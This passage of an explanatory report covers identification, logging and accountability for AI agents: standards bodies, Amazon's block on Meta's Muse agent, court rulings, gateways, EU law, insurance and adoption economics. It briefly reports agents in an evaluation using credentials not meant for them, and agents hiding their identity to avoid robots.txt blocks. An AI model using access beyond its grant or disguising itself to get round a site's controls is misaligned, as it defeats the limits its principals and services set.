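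Agentproto's proponents were asking for a session layer, while a participant noted that the next version of MCP would remove sessions from the protocol. Another replied that this would not matter because the new layer would sit below MCP. Someone else asked why the MCP and A2A communities would rebuild their systems on an IETF layer when those systems already handle sessions and context at scale. These communities may be willing to cooperate, since someone from MCP had proposed a change to agentproto's charter.

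The ITU's work also overlaps with the IETF's. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs Study Group 17, told the IETF session that it should draw on the ITU's work and avoid redefining identity and semantics that others were already working on. Debora Comparin, who co-chairs the ITU focus group, wants to avoid repeating the history of human digital identity, which still works poorly across borders after years of effort, but the number of groups involved will make that difficult.

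National rules could divide the field further. China has a seven-part national standard for connecting agents and the national identity system that He and colleagues helped to design. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes an emerging division of labour in which the UN coordinates, standards bodies write technical requirements and national governments enforce them. The UN General Assembly is due to discuss responsible AI at an informal meeting on 15 December.

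These efforts even define "delegation" differently. In OAuth, the traveller delegates to the first agent. The World Bank calls that first grant a mandate and uses "delegation" only for passing the authority on. For the flight, an auditor would count three delegations under OAuth's definition, but one mandate and two delegations under the World Bank's.

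## Getting agents and services to take part

Even a finished standard would not have helped the traveller if the booking agency had never adopted it. Services that deal with agents can refuse unidentified ones, companies can control their own agents, lawmakers can require logs, and business partners and insurers can write record-keeping requirements into contracts.

Which of these approaches works depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems that one organisation governs, systems whose members have agreed on common rules, and open environments with no central authority. With each step from the first to the third, an individual company can apply fewer of the controls itself. The flight case falls somewhere between the second and the third.

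### Amazon's block on Muse

Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the United States on 8 September 2026. More than 10 million people had set it up by October, and Meta's chief executive called shopping its top use (Herrera, 2026, *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*). Amazon began blocking Muse from its store on 20 September, after Meta declined its request to remove the store from Muse (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

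Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) define an agent as any software that acts autonomously or semi-autonomously for somebody. An agent that visits the store must:

- include the text "Agent/[agent name]" in every web request
- not imitate human typing or browsing, or solve tests meant to tell people from computers
- answer truthfully if asked whether it is human
- not get around any block, and stay away if Amazon asks it to

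Amazon may also restrict any agent at its sole discretion. The identification rules were still in place in August 2026, according to *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements* by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms. ConductAtlas labels the clause unique among the 352 platforms it tracks.

Amazon complained that Meta never told it Muse would use its store, that the agent doesn't identify itself while browsing, and that it appears to capture and save customers' credentials. A spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which Amazon thinks should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

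Meta did not respond to reporters' questions about the block in September, but its launch announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), had already explained that passwords go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. A separate program called Sentinel inserts the real password as a request leaves Muse's virtual machine, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*. Meta's account is mostly compatible with Amazon's, since Meta agrees that it stores credentials and denies only that the model can read them. The companies disagree about how risky this is. As of 22 September, Search Engine Journal had found no independent check of Meta's design, and Amazon had published no evidence for its concern.

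Meta's own description of Muse supports Amazon's position on identification. Meta told users that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity". Amazon's order log would therefore list the customer as the buyer, just as the airline's log would if an agent used the traveller's login. Meta gives each user a complete audit trail of what Muse has done. But if a customer blamed Muse for a bad purchase, the only record of Muse's involvement would be that trail, produced by Meta, which runs Muse.

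### Why a text label proves little

The label that Amazon requires goes in the user agent string, a line of text in which software describes itself to a website. Any program can put any text there, so a thief's program could call itself "Agent/Muse" and Muse could call itself an ordinary browser. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine compares the label to stating your name at an unmonitored door. Even an accurate label would give an auditor only the name of a product that millions of people use.

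A digital signature would prevent forgery, and the IETF's Web Bot Auth group is working on a way for agents to sign their web requests. Sentinel already inserts passwords into Muse's outgoing requests, so it could probably add a signature too. The main obstacle is therefore unlikely to be technical.

A signature doesn't help when an agent sends no label. Muse uses a real browser, so a website has to work out that it isn't dealing with a person before it can turn Muse away. Amazon detected Muse but hasn't explained how. Infosecurity Magazine attributes the detection to patterns in Muse's traffic and calls the method expensive and brittle. A small hotel probably couldn't do the same. It could instead make every visitor prove they are human, which would annoy its customers and might require them to give up some privacy.

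Agents also have a good reason not to identify themselves. Many websites use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors, by name, to stay out of some or all of the site. On 22 September, Amazon used this file to ask 99 named agents to stay out of its entire store. Visitors that the file doesn't name fall under general rules, which leave the product pages open. An agent that follows the file therefore gets better access if Amazon doesn't know its name. According to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, the AI company Perplexity chose not to send a label that would have let Amazon block its shopping agent.

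Even if Muse identified itself by signing every request, Amazon could still keep it out of the store on commercial grounds. By 25 November the two companies were negotiating an end to the block, and Herrera names search results and advertising as two major issues. A shopping agent could bypass the advertising that earns Amazon $68.6 billion a year, and Amazon's chief executive wants outside agents to offer a "fair exchange of value".

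A service's power to refuse agents also depends on its size. Amazon can afford to turn away an agent with 10 million users, but a small airline might lose more in sales than it saved by avoiding disputes. A service that accepts every valid credential may also admit the wrong agent, since agents in a 2026 evaluation used credentials that were not meant for them.

### What the courts have left to websites

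Amazon first tried to keep agents out of its store with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law from 1986. It sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of the password-protected parts of the store.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled that order on 4 August. Comet's assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court therefore held that the user had accessed Amazon's computers and Perplexity had not. It called the assistant a tool, not a person (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). It also found that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals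 Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

The court's narrow ruling left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, such as tort law, and what would happen if a company controlled its agent so closely that the company itself counted as the visitor. Muse might be such a case, because it runs in Meta's cloud rather than on the shopper's computer. Where the software runs makes little difference to the shopper or the store, so it would be an odd basis for deciding who is responsible.

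The court also left Amazon free to regulate its users through its terms of service, and Amazon relied on those terms in the notice it showed Muse's users. But the terms are an agreement with shoppers, and all of Amazon's complaints are about Meta. Amazon could close a customer's account, but that would punish the customer for Meta's design. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman worries that people could face legal trouble if they don't first check every website's permission rules.

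### Gateways inside a company

A company has much more control over its own agents. It can route their tool calls through a gateway and keep all passwords there, so an agent that bypasses the gateway can't log in anywhere. The gateway can check whether a particular agent may start a purchase for a particular customer at that moment. Infosecurity Magazine recommends that a person approve payments, delivery addresses and changes to login details. At the booking agency, a gateway like this could have stopped the agent from raising a 280-euro limit to 2,000 euros.

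Gateways are the easiest form of enforcement to introduce because no other company has to agree to them. But the travel agency's gateway has no power over the airline, and an employee who uses a personal agent on a personal phone bypasses it. The agency also chooses the gateway's rules and keeps its records. If the agency earns commission on expensive seats, it may not want a rule against booking them.

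Sentinel is a consumer version of the same idea. It must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet, and Muse asks the user before it buys anything. This gives the user some protection against Muse's mistakes, but it protects Amazon much less, because Meta designed both programs and Amazon has no say in what Sentinel allows.

A large company can use its purchasing power to press services to take part. An employer that books 50,000 flights a year could set its gateway to buy only from airlines that return a signed receipt. Some airlines would probably agree in order to keep the business. An individual traveller doesn't have this bargaining power.

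### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act requires logs only from systems it classes as high-risk. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Companies that provide or use them must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and credit scoring but not travel booking, so the duty to keep logs would probably apply to an agent that screened the traveller's job application but not to the one that bought the ticket. Six months is also a short time to keep travel logs, because those for a September holiday booked in January could be deleted before departure.

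Companies mostly decide what their logs contain. The Act sets minimum fields only for certain biometric systems, which must record details such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. Other logs must help to identify risks and monitor how the system works. These duties do not require a common vocabulary, a shared trace identifier or a record of who delegated what, so companies could all obey the law and still produce logs that nobody could join together.

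Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

The Act separately requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. This duty covers only disclosure to people, so it would not require a shopping agent to identify itself to an online store's web server.

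### Who pays when an agent gets it wrong

Liability rules can encourage record-keeping indirectly, by making a company without records more likely to lose in court. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If a company fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes that the product was defective, and the company has to prove otherwise. The directive would not give the booking agency a reason to keep its logs in the traveller's case, because it covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, and the traveller's complaint is about an overpriced ticket.

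Other rules stop companies from blaming their software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Under a California law in force since January 2026, companies that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend themselves by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

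None of these rules divides liability along a delegation chain. A court hearing the flight case would have to apply ordinary contract and agency law, asking what each company had promised and whether its agent had exceeded its authority. Delegation records would help a lot with both questions. The traveller would probably claim against the company that sold the ticket or took the instruction, and that company could then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

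### Contracts, certification and insurance

Contracts can require more than the law does, as long as one side needs the other's business. Amazon has more power over its merchants than over Meta, because many merchants depend on it for their income. EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Banned AI Agents From Its Seller Platform* describes a new section of Amazon's merchant contract, which requires any agent that a merchant uses on Amazon's systems to identify itself as automated, follow Amazon's Agent Policy and stop when Amazon tells it to.

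Merchants had trouble working out what Amazon's AI agent policy covered. One asked on the forum whether GETIDA, a widely used service that recovers money Amazon owes to sellers, counted as an agent. Amazon had not answered there when PPC Land published *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline*. Another merchant noticed that the link to the policy led to the wrong page. Small merchants may not have lawyers to ask, as large ones do, so they may have to guess or stop using a helpful tool.

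Separate contracts also add work for developers. Infosecurity Magazine points out that if every platform sets its own rules, developers have to build a custom handshake for each one. Mapping every vocabulary directly to every other creates the same problem.

Certification lets one inspection serve many customers. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also arranges insurance for AI agents, has a certification standard for them called AIUC-1. It requires logging the system's activity so that people can investigate incidents. If an airline dealt only with certified agents, their operators would have a commercial reason to keep logs. But a certificate confirms only that the agency keeps records. The airline and the traveller still need a contractual right to see them, and the three companies' records need common identifiers.

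An insurer can refuse to pay a claim that its customer can't document, or charge more to a company with poor logs. It also benefits from good records, because after paying a claim it can try to recover the money from the company at fault. However, an insurer can't influence a company that doesn't buy insurance. And with few past claims to learn from, it will struggle to judge how much a good log is worth.

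Some protection doesn't require an audit. According to Meta, when Muse pays through Link, a payment service from Stripe, eligible purchases come with a return guarantee and free returns. For a 30-euro toaster ordered by mistake, this is much better than an investigation. But it doesn't prevent the same mistake from happening again, and some purchases, such as a seat on a flight that has already left, are hard to return.

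### The cost of going first

Suppose the booking agency is deciding whether to keep records that auditors can join with other companies' records. It would cost 10,000 euros a year. The agency has 1,000 disputed bookings a year and saves 40 euros on each one for which the traveller's agent and the airline also kept such records. If a share *p* of the other companies takes part, and they do so independently of each other, both records exist for *p*² of the disputes. The agency's yearly gain is then

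1,000 × 40 × *p*² − 10,000

| Share of other companies taking part | Disputes with complete records | Agency's yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | −9,600 euros |
| 30% | 90 | −6,400 euros |
| 50% | 250 | 0 |
| 70% | 490 | 9,600 euros |
| 90% | 810 | 22,400 euros |

Joining loses money until half of the other companies have joined. If every company faces similar figures, none of them wants to go first, even though nearly all would gain if they joined at the same time. Longer chains raise the threshold. With five companies, the share of disputes with complete records falls to *p*⁴, so the agency breaks even only when about 71% of the others take part.

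The model is more pessimistic than it should be because it assumes that companies choose their partners at random. An agency that sells mostly one airline's seats mainly needs that airline to join, so pairs of companies that do a lot of business together could start without waiting for others. The agency's own logs also help its engineers find faults, even if no other company takes part.

In another respect the model is too optimistic, because it assumes that complete records save the agency money. An agency that is often at fault would lose more disputes if it kept complete records. The airline would pay to issue receipts that mostly help travellers and other companies. Such companies are unlikely to join voluntarily at any value of *p*.

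The payment card industry has dealt with a similar problem. In October 2015, the main US card networks changed who pays for fraud with counterfeit cards. If only the bank or only the shop had switched to chip cards, the one that hadn't switched bore the loss. This gave each side a reason to switch without waiting for the other.

Card networks could apply the same rule to purchases by agents, so that the company without records pays for the disputed ticket. If this cost the agency an average of 15 euros per dispute, it would lose 15,000 euros a year by staying out. Joining for 10,000 euros would be worthwhile even if nobody else had joined. Visa and Mastercard have already launched their own schemes for agent payments and could add this rule to them. But each network would probably write the rule for its own scheme, so the agency might have to keep several kinds of record.

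### Should identification be compulsory?

While identification is voluntary, agents that identify themselves risk being refused service, and agents that don't avoid that risk. A law requiring all agents to identify themselves would reduce this disadvantage, at least among companies that regulators can fine. Established companies like Meta would probably comply, though thieves would not. The airline's log would then name any agent that complied, and the auditor could compare that record with the agency's.

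Critics of such a law could point to what companies have done with similar powers. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026), filed in the Perplexity case on behalf of the digital rights group and four other organisations, argues that letting website owners police access tools would harm competition. It cites an estimate that airlines' efforts to undermine fare comparison services cost consumers $7.3 billion a year, with prices sometimes rising by more than 20%. The brief is about anti-hacking law, but compulsory labels would make the same policing easier, and an expensive airline would want to refuse an agent that looks for cheap flights.

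Lawmakers could answer this by combining the duty to identify with a right of access. EU payment law does so for banks. With a customer's consent, a licensed payment firm may use the customer's online bank account, but it must identify itself to the bank with a certificate. The bank may refuse only for objective reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access, and it must report those reasons to the regulator. Before these rules, many such firms logged in with customers' passwords and looked like the customers, much as Muse does on Amazon.

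Shops are harder to regulate in this way than banks, which already had a regulator. Amazon's comparison with restaurants is also reasonable for a small shop, which may not want thousands of automated visitors. A right of access would be easier to justify against a company as large as Amazon, because its refusal removes a big part of the market from an agent's search.

Compulsory identification could also prevent undercover testing. McSherry and colleagues describe how the news organisation ProPublica used software that posed as an ordinary Amazon customer, and found that the site was hiding the best deals from many people. In another study, researchers used automated tools to send enquiries to Airbnb hosts, who were 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names. If the software had identified itself, the companies or hosts could have treated it differently. A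 law could limit the duty to actions with legal or financial consequences, such as buying a ticket or changing an account. This would exclude ProPublica's page views, but the enquiries to Airbnb hosts are a borderline case and might need a research exemption.

The other main objection is that compulsory identification favours large firms. Whether it does depends mostly on what the law requires. Publishing a key and signing requests would cost a start-up very little, whereas a licence, an annual audit and an insurance policy might keep it out of the market. Having no common rule also favours large firms, since any deal over Muse is expected to need approval from the chief executives of both Amazon and Meta, and few start-ups could get a meeting with either. A modest law would require only a signature that can be traced to a registered company. To protect privacy, the user's name could stay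 sealed unless a dispute required it.
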